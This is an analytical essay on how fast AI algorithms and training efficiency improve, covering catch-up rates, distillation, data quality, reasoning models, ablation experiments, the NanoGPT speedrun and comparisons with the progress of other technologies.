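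Other defensible choices with much the same data also gave different estimates. Estimating k from all models at once, instead of within families, gave 2.7× a year. This is probably too low, because newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, so the method attributes the effects of both to compute. A regression on compute and release date gave 20×. Tracking the models with the best algorithms for their time, instead of the most capable ones, gave 9×. Treating 6× as a measurement with an ordinary margin of error would therefore be a mistake.

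Scher's average is fragile for a different reason. It depends heavily on the estimate at a score of 45, where the compute needed fell at a rate of about 30,000× a year. That rate is extrapolated from less than seven months of data, over which the fitted line falls about 300-fold. Leaving out that level reduces the weighted average from 57× to about 25× but hardly changes the median, so the median is the better summary of his data.

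The same problem can produce absurd estimates when comparing two good models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and used about a fifth of the training compute for similar performance, because the two companies were not equally efficient. Ho and colleagues point out that a careless reader could mistake this difference for one month of algorithmic progress and calculate a gain of 5^12, or 244 million times, a year.

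### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher says that his figures measure catch-up progress, not frontier progress, which is the increase in the best attainable capability due to better methods. Frontier progress is much harder to measure because researchers have to know what the old methods would have achieved with far more compute than anyone used with them. They usually estimate this by training a series of small models with the old method and extrapolating.

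There are good reasons to expect catch-up to be faster than frontier progress. Once a company has shown that something is possible, its competitors know it is worth attempting, and some of them learn how it was done. They may also be able to train on the first model's answers. But frontier progress could look faster when measured in compute. If extra compute has almost stopped helping at the frontier, even a small improvement in method can do as much as a very large increase in compute.

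The starting point also affects the catch-up rate. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that Scher's results depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The developers of these models are widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute, which makes the models easy for later ones to beat. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, but the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that he had been wrong about the main cause of the high rates. He still thought 16× might be somewhat too high, but agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up.

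Scher and Shah also made similar forecasts. In September 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, 20 times less. Shah predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 13 times less. A fair check of these forecasts would have to use the 2025 version of the index, because Artificial Analysis changes the index's contents over time.

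Shah's remaining doubt was partly that developers tune newer models to the tests, which may make older models look further behind than they are. Ho and colleagues had looked for this effect in their data by comparing benchmarks whose results leading companies advertise with benchmarks that no leading company reports. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the advertised ones, equal to less than three months of frontier progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. Tuning may still inflate the estimates a little, but it is unlikely to make a 3× gain look like 16×.

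### Do harder capabilities become cheap faster?

Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell much faster for better models. In the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores, the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 in the lowest band. They suggest that developers may have used efficiency techniques more heavily in the stronger models. A new capability is also expensive at first, so its price has more room to fall.

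Training compute does not show the same pattern. Ho and colleagues looked for falls in compute within narrow bands of capability, much as Scher did. The compute needed fell 5× a year in the lowest band, as much as 400× in the middle and only 2× in the two highest. For the three highest levels with a usable rate, Scher found yearly falls of 2×, 11× and 6×, but each rate is based on just two record-setting models released within two months of each other. We should not assume from the price data that the compute needed to train models with the newest capabilities will also fall unusually fast.

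### Distillation and better data

In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT and needed 3% of the compute. If BERT took 100 units of compute to train, producing DistilBERT from scratch would take 103 units, but researchers who look only at the final training run would count 3, an apparent 33-fold saving over BERT.

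The saving from distillation is available only to those who already have the larger model, so it would not have helped anyone build the first model as good as BERT. Distillation therefore belongs in a catch-up rate, but including it can mislead people who want to know how quickly the frontier would advance without more compute.

Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate, which was a gain of 6× a year. Including them lowered the estimate to 5×, which suggests that distillation is not the main reason their estimate differs from Scher's. But companies often don't disclose whether they have distilled a model, so some distilled models could be in the main sample. For example, Ho and colleagues think OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5.

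Better data could matter more. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, and Ho notes that a gain of 10× a year would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. He doubts that algorithms alone could explain this, because the two models have similar designs but very different training data. Developers used to train on more or less raw web pages. They now filter the pages heavily, add text written by other models, and pay experts for examples. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue in the year before Ho wrote.

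Ho therefore prefers the term "software progress" and thinks that data may account for most of this progress. He also takes seriously the possibility that some algorithms save more compute at larger scales, as experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest. But he points out that models improved a good deal over the previous year with little growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by algorithms whose savings grow with scale.

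An estimate that holds only capability fixed can't separate better data from better algorithms, and neither can the year terms in the 2024 equation. In some cases the two aren't clearly distinct. For example, AlphaGo Zero's better algorithm produced better data through self-play.

### What reasoning models added

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from reasoning models, which had come too late for the 2024 study. Benchmark scores rise fairly predictably with pre-training compute, so they extrapolated from the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4o to estimate how much more pre-training compute it would have needed to match o1, the company's first full reasoning model. On GPQA and two mathematics benchmarks, it would have needed about ten times as much.

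A single tenfold gain can greatly raise a rate measured over a short period. Spread over two years, it multiplies the yearly gain by 3.2, but over the eleven years of the 2024 study it would do so by only 1.2. A steady 3× a year from pre-training, combined with one tenfold jump in two years, comes to 9.5× a year, close to Ho's best guess of 10×. He did not calculate his guess this way, but the arithmetic shows that the 2024 estimate and the newer ones can both be about right. It also means that 10× may not last unless developers find another improvement as large as reasoning.

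Some evidence suggests that the gain extended beyond a few benchmarks. Since September 2024, scores on Epoch AI's capability index have risen by only 6 points a year for models that do not reason, compared with 14 at the frontier. Better algorithms explain only part of this difference, because companies also put more of their effort into reasoning models.

Ho and Berg suggest that about half of the benefit of reasoning came from training, since a reasoning model still does better than its predecessor when its reasoning is switched off. The other half depends on compute used when the model answers. Anyone who counts only training compute will record the whole improvement as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance.

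Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how this can happen. Scher found that Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model cost more to use, because its price per token was about the same and it wrote far more tokens per answer. Reasoning wasn't the only cause of the improvement, since the two models already performed very similarly before the final training that taught them to follow instructions and reason. The pair isn't typical, because Scher chose them partly for being unusually efficient for their time.

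Shah thinks that training compute is no longer a good measure of what people pay for a capability. Scher replied that the cost of use is usually trivial for the dangers he worries about. In one study he cites, a working cyberattack cost about $24. Shah accepted this for dangerous tasks but argued that the cost of use matters for most of the useful work that models can only just do. Shah's argument is stronger for economic questions. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models rose 3 to 18 times a year, and that roughly half of the progress on GPQA-Diamond came with higher spending per run.

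### Byrnes's case against a rapid exponential

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the core learning algorithms of large language models (LLMs) have improved much less than these figures suggest. He accepts that the transformer was a major advance, as was a 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against the amount of training text. Beyond these, he thinks improvements in design and training have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

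Among other things, Byrnes criticises the 2024 estimate. Suppose the efficiency advantage of transformers over the older recurrent networks was ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. Then the advantage would have grown tenfold over those seven years even if nobody had invented anything and developers had only trained larger transformers. Byrnes thinks it is very confusing to call this algorithmic progress, since the algorithm would not have changed.

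A commenter replied that the equation might not lead to this mistake. After 2018, the data include models of different sizes from different years. If later models had been no better than earlier ones with the same compute, fitting the equation should have shown no progress. This is correct in principle, but compute and release date rose together so closely that the data may not be good enough to separate their effects. Ho largely accepts Byrnes's point, and writes in his essay that almost all existing estimates were misleading about where the gains came from.

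Byrnes also disputes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes takes this to imply at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years, which he does not believe. He suspects that Anthropic counts some gains twice. For example, suppose a company's chips spend 60% of their capacity on useful arithmetic. The company buys more chips, and the figure drops to 40% because the chips have to wait for one another. Its engineers then raise it back to 60%. Their work is valuable, but anyone who counts it as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, and also counts all the new chips as extra compute, has counted the same improvement twice.

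The warning about double counting is sound, and published figures support it. Another commenter collected the shares of peak capacity that large training runs achieved between 2019 and 2025, which ranged only from 30% to 55%, with no steady rise. But Byrnes's reading of Amodei is less fair. Amodei gave fourfold a year as the current rate and cited a 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold. If the rate had risen smoothly between the two over five years, the total gain would have been about 120-fold.

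To check his own account, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small language model that Andrej Karpathy trained in 2026. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that this reduction is the product of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from better use of the hardware and 8× from better data.

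Only the total is measured, and how it divides is his guess. Without his figure for hardware, the gain is 100-fold over seven years, or 1.9× a year from algorithms, data and engineering together. This is well below 3× a year, which would have given over 2,000-fold. Rates measured on large models evidently do not apply to a model as small as GPT-2. Another of Ho's examples gives a similar result at a larger scale. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, which implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

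Some of the replies changed Byrnes's mind. He first estimated a gain of 3 to 5 times beyond the transformer and the 2022 correction, then raised it to 10 times after a commenter listed many techniques in recent Chinese models that he had overlooked. Another commenter objected to his view that gains from reasoning and other post-training methods can't be expressed as savings in compute. That objection is sound, because a small model with this training can match a larger one without it. Ho and Berg made this comparison.

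The comments also include evidence that the calendar year can be a poor proxy for the quality of algorithms. Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two families of openly published models from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with about a tenth of their compute. Byrnes thinks Gopher's data may explain this, since DeepMind had about twenty times as much text from books. Whatever the reason, DeepMind was ahead of the other developers by more than two years of typical progress. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that ignoring such differences could badly bias the 2024 estimate, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. His own 2025 estimate with two colleagues was nevertheless 3× a year, with an interval of 2 to 40.

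### Which rate answers which question

The catch-up rate, including distillation, is the one to use for estimating when a less well-funded group could train a model as good as today's best. Scher, Shah and Ho all put it well above 3× a year, and a reasonable central guess is about 10 to 20×. In the example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, two years of progress at 3× a year cut the chips needed from 10,000 to about 1,000. At 16× a year, the number would fall to about 40, which would be much harder for inspectors to find. A treaty that kept powerful models out of general use would make distillation harder, so the catch-up rate might be lower under one.

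Ho and colleagues provide the most useful estimate for predicting how fast the best models would improve if companies could not obtain more compute. They estimate that methods alone add about 0.3 units of capability a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), a little over half of the recent pace. The catch-up rate is the wrong one for this prediction. Their estimate includes gains from better data and assumes that improvements work equally well at every scale, which they could not test.

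The most relevant figure for a business deciding when to replace a costly process with AI is the fall in the price of a given result, which is 5 to 10× a year. The 3× figure is more relevant to economists who already count cheaper hardware separately. Gundlach's 1.6× and Byrnes's 1.3× come closest to measuring progress in the learning algorithms themselves, with data held constant. Both are imprecise, but they are far below the rates people usually quote.

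### What the laboratories could disclose

AI companies could narrow these ranges considerably without revealing how their methods work. The most useful data would come from models of several sizes, up to near the frontier, trained with the same algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues had to rely on 12 Llama models to estimate k. In the worked example, the gain ranged from 24× at k = 0.12 to 4× at k = 0.20. If better data had placed k between 0.16 and 0.18, the range would have been about 8× to 5×.

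Companies could also report the compute they use after pre-training. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Outsiders rarely know how much compute such training takes, or how much the developer used on larger models whose answers the smaller one learned from. Reporting both totals would show how much of an apparent saving was compute used elsewhere. Gundlach and colleagues similarly ask people who run benchmarks to publish the cost of each result.

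Separating the effects of better algorithms from those of better data would take an experiment. A company could train one model with its 2023 methods on its current data and another with its current methods on its 2023 data, then compare both with its actual 2023 and current models. Repeating this at several scales would be expensive, but companies could do it because only they have the old code and data.

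## Do improvements in AI algorithms build on one another?

An efficiency gain of several thousandfold could come from dozens of small improvements multiplied together, or from one or two large changes. To find out which, Hans Gundlach and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) trained language models with older and newer components and tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They published the results in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025), and a 2026 revision lowered several of the figures.

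### Taking a modern transformer apart

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or replace one component of a system and measure how much worse the system performs. The MIT team started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and swapped in older components one at a time. They tried several learning rates for each version, so that a bad choice would not make a component look worse than it was. They then compared how much compute each version needed to get to a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

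| Change | Purpose of the component | Compute-efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each block instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) | Optimizer: decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Marks the position of each token | 1.44× |
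| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Activation function: transforms values within a layer | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | A simpler way to normalize | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Set how the size of training steps changes over time | under 1.05× |

The team did not train mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. They estimated from earlier studies that this design gives at most a twofold gain. Even with generous allowances for everything untested, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold, leaving a factor of more than 200 unexplained. They also noticed that papers introducing a technique usually reported larger gains from it than later papers that used it as a baseline.

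Together, the changes produced a smaller gain than multiplying their separate gains would predict. For four of the changes, the predicted gain was 3.55×. But when the team reversed all four at once, producing a "Retro" transformer much like the 2017 original, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one. They found a similar shortfall when they included the switch from the older LSTM design to transformers, with a predicted gain of 21.7× and a measured gain of 7.9×.

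The result in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is better evidence that the improvements depend on each other than that they overlap, although the paper's term for them, "sub-multiplicative", suggests overlap. Suppose an old system needs 100 units of compute. Improvement A alone cuts this to 90, B alone also cuts it to 90, and both together cut it to 50. Removing A from the finished system raises the compute from 50 to 90, a factor of 1.8, and removing B does the same. Multiplying the two factors gives 3.2, although the true combined gain is 2. If A and B had eliminated the same waste, taking out only one of them would not have raised the compute, and the product would have been too small.

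The team's explanation fits this reading. They compare the problem to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform even worse than in a Model T. With four or more components, the arithmetic is less strict than with two. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 1.33× figure comes from curves fitted to many training runs, but when the team compared individual runs, they got 2.7×, which is much closer to the product.

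### Gains that grow with compute

The experiments on small models did not explain the missing gain, so the team looked for scale-dependent improvements, which increase compute efficiency more when more compute is used.

A small difference in scaling exponents can produce a large gain in compute efficiency. Suppose that error falls as C^−0.05 with an old method and as C^−0.06 with a new one, where C is training compute measured as a multiple of the amount at which the two methods do equally well. The old method needs C^1.2 units of compute to match the new method at C, because (C^1.2)^−0.05 = C^−0.06. The gain is therefore C^1.2 / C = C^0.2, which is about 4× when C is 10^3 and 16× when C is 10^6. The new method's advantage would keep growing as training runs grew, even if the method never changed again.

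The MIT team found a difference of this kind between LSTMs and transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network, and it was the leading design for language before the transformer. They trained both designs at a range of sizes, with transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted this formula to the best results at each level of compute:

loss = 1.9 + A × C^−α

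Here 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model could remove, and C is training compute in FLOP. In the revised version, α is 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the Retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The switch from LSTMs to transformers therefore changed scaling a great deal, while the improvements made to transformers after 2017 hardly affected it. With these exponents, the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in compute.

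The team identified one other change whose benefit depends strongly on scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI, led by Jared Kaplan, advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Under their formula, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected this in 2022 and recommended increasing both about equally. According to the formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, but about 7 at 10^23. Part of the measured progress therefore came from correcting a mistake that wasted a larger share of compute as training runs grew.

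With these two changes included, the team could account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, and the scale-dependent changes made up 89% of it on a logarithmic scale. The revision lowers the total to 3,360-fold but barely changes that share. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses the original figures to illustrate how much the gain depends on growing compute. It compares a gain of 21,400-fold by 2025 for the largest training runs with one of 155-fold for runs held at 10^18 FLOP.

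The experiments support Byrnes's objection that an algorithm can appear to improve when nobody has changed it. The MIT team calculate that if a developer trained the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute each time, its efficiency would rise by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stay at 2× relative to an ordinary transformer. Compute in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year, so part of the smooth exponential trend in algorithmic efficiency may reflect the smooth growth of spending.

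### How reliable is the reconstruction?

The largest of these training runs used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The team took the 2025 frontier to be 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a million times as much, and nobody has trained an LSTM at anything near that scale. A small error in the exponents therefore greatly changes the estimated gain. With the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP unchanged, the total gain by 2023 would be 485-fold if the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's were 25% smaller, and 35,860-fold if it were 25% larger.

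Earlier studies also disagree about whether architecture affects scaling. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers scaled better than LSTMs at modelling speech. Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference between transformers and designs that were part LSTM. The MIT team's LSTM had only one layer, but this was probably not a handicap, since a two-layer version did worse at every size. However, the team trained on passages of only 128 tokens. Transformers are especially good at using distant text, so experiments with such short passages may understate their advantage.

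The exact total is thus very uncertain, but the main finding is more secure because the same two changes accounted for most of the gain under every alternative assumption the team tried.

Mixture-of-experts models may strengthen the finding. Forethought cites one study that puts their gain at 7× at 10^22 FLOP and another that puts it at 20× at 10^20 FLOP. Both studies found that the gain grows with compute, yet the higher number is for the smaller amount of compute, so it would be unwise to rely on either. But if the gain does grow, the MIT team were wrong to treat it as a fixed 2×, and even more of the progress depends on scale.

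There is much less evidence about other recent improvements. In the capability equation that Ho and colleagues used, a scale-dependent improvement would raise the slope k, so the same increase in compute would add more capability. They assumed that k stayed the same and left the question of whether it changes to future work. Their estimates of k for Meta's models are uncertain, but they decrease from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1. This gives no sign of scale-dependent progress since 2023, though it does not rule it out.

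### Stacking improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Entrants train a transformer with about 124 million parameters on text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, until its loss falls to 3.28. All entrants use a machine with eight H100 chips. Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, publishes the code behind each record, so the next entrant can start from it.

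*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the records, and it lists the changes behind the early ones. The gains in the table are calculated from the times.

| Record | Main change | Gain over the previous record |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | Starting point: a version of GPT-2 | — |
| 31.4 minutes | Better learning rate, rotary position encoding | 1.43× |
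| 24.9 minutes | Muon, a new optimizer | 1.26× |
| 22.3 minutes | Improvements to Muon | 1.12× |
| 15.2 minutes | Several changes to the architecture | 1.47× |
| 13.1 minutes | Dividing Muon's extra work among the chips | 1.16× |
| 12.0 minutes | Newer version of the PyTorch software library | 1.09× |
| 10.8 minutes | Separate parameters for reading and predicting tokens | 1.11× |
| 8.2 minutes | Extra connections between layers, and other adjustments | 1.32× |
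| 7.8 minutes | Less precise numbers in part of the calculation | 1.05× |

Entrants achieved all of this between May and November 2024. By January 2025 they had cut the record to 3 minutes. Progress then almost stopped until July, after which the record fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recounts. By February 2026 the record was 95.2 seconds, 28 times as fast as the starting point.

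A list of the methods in use by July 2025 still includes rotary encoding, Muon, the extra connections and two of the architectural changes from October 2024, and new techniques kept producing gains on top of these. This suggests that the improvements accumulated. The fact that the gains in the table multiply to the total does not show this by itself, because each gain is defined as a ratio to the record before it.

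Most of the improvement came from learning more from each piece of text. The competition's own notes, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *RWKV-7*, report that the 7.8-minute record needed 1.7 billion tokens instead of 10 billion. The amount of text fell by a factor of 5.9, and training became 5.8 times as fast. Gundlach's later analysis of the competition up to 2026 similarly attributes almost all of the time saved to performing fewer operations, and only a factor of about 1.1 to running them more efficiently.

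A 28-fold gain in under two years amounts to about 7× a year, far more than Gundlach's estimate of 1.6×. Most of the difference comes from the choice of start date. The 2024 starting point was essentially GPT-2, a 2019 model, and entrants could quickly add techniques that other researchers had invented in the meantime. Gundlach therefore spread the gain over the seven years from 2019.

The speedrun is good evidence that improvements accumulate within one design at one scale. The rules fix the model's size, which encourages tricks that work only at that size and hides improvements that help only with far more compute. Jordan agrees that some of the methods are unlikely to scale. When he applied the October 2024 methods to a model of 1.5 billion parameters, he matched the GPT-2 of that size for $233 instead of $576, a saving of 2.5×. By then, the small model trained about 3.5 times as fast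 as it had at the start. The two comparisons use different tests, but they suggest that much, but not all, of the gain carried over to the larger model.

Muon has spread furthest. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used it to train its large model Kimi K2, according to *Aster* (2026). *Aster* describes an AI system of the same name that set the 95.2-second record, improving on the previous record by 1.6%, mainly by handling memory better. Two other AI systems had earlier contributed gains of 0.9% and 1.3%. The company Prime Intellect ran AI agents on a version of the speedrun in which entrants may change only the optimizer and its settings. It found that the agents were very good at combining known methods but needed new human records to keep improving.

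### Do better data and better algorithms multiply?

The speedrun keeps the training data fixed, so it can't show whether improvements in data and in algorithms combine. Patel and Han's *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) tests this directly. They chose one published training method and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

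Over six years, better data gave a 12-fold gain at 10^19 FLOP of compute, and better methods gave a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han estimate the combined gain at 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over the whole period. The improvements did accumulate, but by much less than the 44-fold gain that would have resulted if they had multiplied fully.

Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, because a model that adds a fixed effect for each method to one for each text collection explains 88% of the variation in scores. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because effects that add up on a test score don't necessarily multiply as savings in compute, and Patel and Han ran each combination in this comparison only once.

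Newer training data did not always give better results. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because their tests were mostly in ordinary English prose. The Pile might well have done better on programming tests.

They also argue that compute savings understate the value of better training methods. Many techniques keep training from failing as models grow, which makes it possible to use more compute. Even with tiny models, the MIT team found it almost impossible to scale up a transformer trained with plain gradient descent if it processed more than 128 passages at a time. A technique that makes a larger run possible may save no compute on a small run, but everything that later builds on the larger run depends on it.

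### Gains that disappear in fair comparisons

Many published improvements fail to carry over to other settings. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested dozens of proposed changes to the transformer, using the same software and tasks for all of them. Most made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mostly small changes or ones originally developed in that software. Narang and colleagues suspected that many reported gains depended on details of the original programs. However, they did not retune the settings for each change, so they may have missed some real improvements.

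Optimizers are a more recent example. Inventors of new optimizers often claim that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford University (2025) checked such claims in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They tuned ten optimizers, including AdamW, with equal care and compared them on models of four sizes. The best new ones, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion.

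Wen's result suggests that the speedrun may exaggerate Muon's value for large models, since it uses a model near the small end of this range. A study cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found instead that Muon barely changed the scaling exponent, which would mean a roughly constant gain across scales. Moonshot used Muon for Kimi K2, which shows that a leading developer found it worthwhile, but not how large the gain was.

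Careful tuning can also shrink or erase an apparent gain. AdamW's advantage over plain gradient descent used to look very large for transformers. Using small batches and settings from a 2025 study, the MIT team measured an advantage of 1.67×, which changed little with scale. Melis and colleagues (2017) had similarly shown that a properly tuned ordinary LSTM could outperform several newer recurrent networks.

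Some techniques help only while data or compute is scarce. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, helped developers in the 2010s whose models would otherwise have memorised their small collections of text. With plenty of text, the MIT team's LSTM did better without dropout, reaching a loss of 5.9 instead of 6.5. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering training data helps when compute is scarce but becomes harmful when there is enough of it.

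Because of these failures, multiplying the gains claimed in individual papers is an unreliable way to estimate progress, but the field as a whole could still be improving. Retraining experiments and the speedrun measure complete systems, so techniques that do not work do not inflate their results.

### What survives a change of approach?

Improvements in AI algorithms have carried over better to new designs than to new approaches. In the 1980s, many companies used expert systems, in which engineers wrote down human specialists' knowledge as rules. Digital Equipment Corporation's XCON, for example, used thousands of rules to choose the right parts for each customer's computer. Better rules improved XCON, and in that sense its improvements accumulated. But a rule about computer cabinets was useless for recognising speech, and almost none of the work on expert systems contributed to the neural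 networks that later became dominant.

Deep learning grew out of the small neural networks that researchers were already training while expert systems were popular. Today's models still use the basic training method from that time, which calculates how each parameter affects the error and adjusts the parameter to reduce it. Karpathy could improve LeCun's 1989 network with modern techniques because the network and the techniques belong to the same line of research.

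The change from LSTMs to transformers discarded much less. The transformer dropped the recurrent design but kept attention, which researchers had first added to recurrent networks for translation. It also used the Adam optimizer, shortcut connections from image recognition, and layer normalization, which was developed with recurrent networks in mind. The largest jump in the MIT team's reconstruction was therefore partly a new combination of older improvements. In an efficiency ratio, the whole jump counts as the transformer's, even though its inventors could not have built it without this earlier work.

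A measured trend cannot show how well progress accumulates across a change of approach, because no ratio can compare the efficiency of XCON, an expert system, with that of a language model. All the efficiency multipliers in this field describe progress within neural networks, and most describe progress within transformers, so they are not evidence that algorithmic progress has accumulated steadily since 1980.

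### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods able to use more and more computing power, above all search and learning, eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. In his view, building in such knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but in the long run progress stalls and the knowledge hinders further work. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

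If Sutton is right, improvements last when they become more useful as computing gets cheaper. The scaling experiments fit this well, since nearly all later language models depend on the one architectural change that had a large effect on scaling. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games and beat its predecessor, also fits.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a few days later in *A Better Lesson*, pointing out that people had not stopped building in knowledge. For instance, they designed the convolutional networks behind deep learning's success with images to process an object in much the same way wherever it appears in a picture. Brooks thought human ingenuity had moved from writing rules to designing networks and collecting data. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, argued that built-in knowledge remains valuable wherever data are scarce.

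Brooks's objection is convincing. An LSTM is also a general learning method that contains no rules of grammar, and developers could have trained ever larger ones, but on the MIT team's figures they would have got far less for the same money. A method had to be more than general and able to use computing power, because somebody also had to find the design that used that power well. Welling's point matters less for ordinary text, which is abundant, than for fields with little data.

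Sutton's lesson is therefore a useful guide to which improvements are likely to last, but it does not show that algorithms are unimportant. It is also hard to refute, because whenever a method based on human knowledge is ahead, its supporters can reply that there has not yet been enough computing power.

### Which form of accumulation fits the evidence?

Within one design and at one scale, progress is closer to multiplicative than additive, provided that researchers measure each gain on top of the existing system. Each improvement saves a share of the remaining compute rather than a fixed amount. In the speedrun, the first improvement saved 13.6 minutes, more than eight times the length of the whole run in February 2026. Later improvements could not save that much, but they continued to save a share of the time that remained. In both the MIT experiments and Patel and Han's, multiplying gains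 that were measured separately gave totals between two and three times too high.

The evidence for the whole period since 2012 best fits the view that algorithmic improvements build on one another, but that this depends on increasing compute. At small scales, the known improvements multiply to a modest total gain. Most of the gain at the frontier comes from a change of architecture and a corrected rule for choosing model size. Both became more valuable because developers kept enlarging their training runs, and neither would have looked impressive in experiments using 10^16 FLOP or less.

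This pattern does not explain all recent progress. The switch from LSTMs to transformers can't have contributed to Scher's catch-up rate of about 16× a year, because the older models in his data were already transformers. An advantage that grows with compute would also shrink in smaller training runs. Better data, distillation and reasoning are more likely causes.

Whether improvements depend on scale matters for proposals to limit the size of training runs. Forethought argues that if most of them do, a cap on training compute would hold back AI for longer than a steady threefold gain each year implies, so there would be less need to restrict research as well. It also argues that if compute keeps growing, restricting research would achieve little, because even a badly built transformer would by now beat an LSTM so easily that somebody would notice the advantage. The first argument is weaker,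 because although a cap would stop developers from exploiting scale-dependent gains, the catch-up figures suggest that they could still do much more each year with the compute they were allowed.

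## Is this pace unusual for a technology, and can it be projected forward?

Many technologies have become cheaper or faster at a fairly steady percentage rate for decades. We can compare AI with them by expressing each trend as a yearly factor of improvement.

### Chips, solar panels and DNA sequencing

Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, or grow 1.4× a year, which became known as Moore's law. Most other products have improved much more slowly. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, examined the costs of 53 technologies and found that many fall exponentially, but at very different rates. After adjusting for inflation, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, so the capacity a dollar buys grew 1.15× a year. Coal still costs about what it did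 in 1890, and electricity from American nuclear plants has become two or three times as expensive.

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2007 that computing performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the standard used, with a major break in the trend around the Second World War. If nearly all of this improvement came between 1940 and 2006, it averaged 1.5× to 1.6× a year.

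OpenAI gives a doubling time of 10 months for DNA sequencing, which is even faster. The yearly factors in the table are calculated from these figures. The last row shows the fall in the price of a given benchmark score.

| Technology | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | since 1890 | none |
| Solar modules | 1956–2013 | 1.15× |
| Transistors on a chip | Moore's law | 1.4× |
| Computing performance | 1940–2006 | 1.5–1.6× |
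| DNA sequencing | — | 2.3× |
| A given AI result | 2024–2025 | 5–10× |

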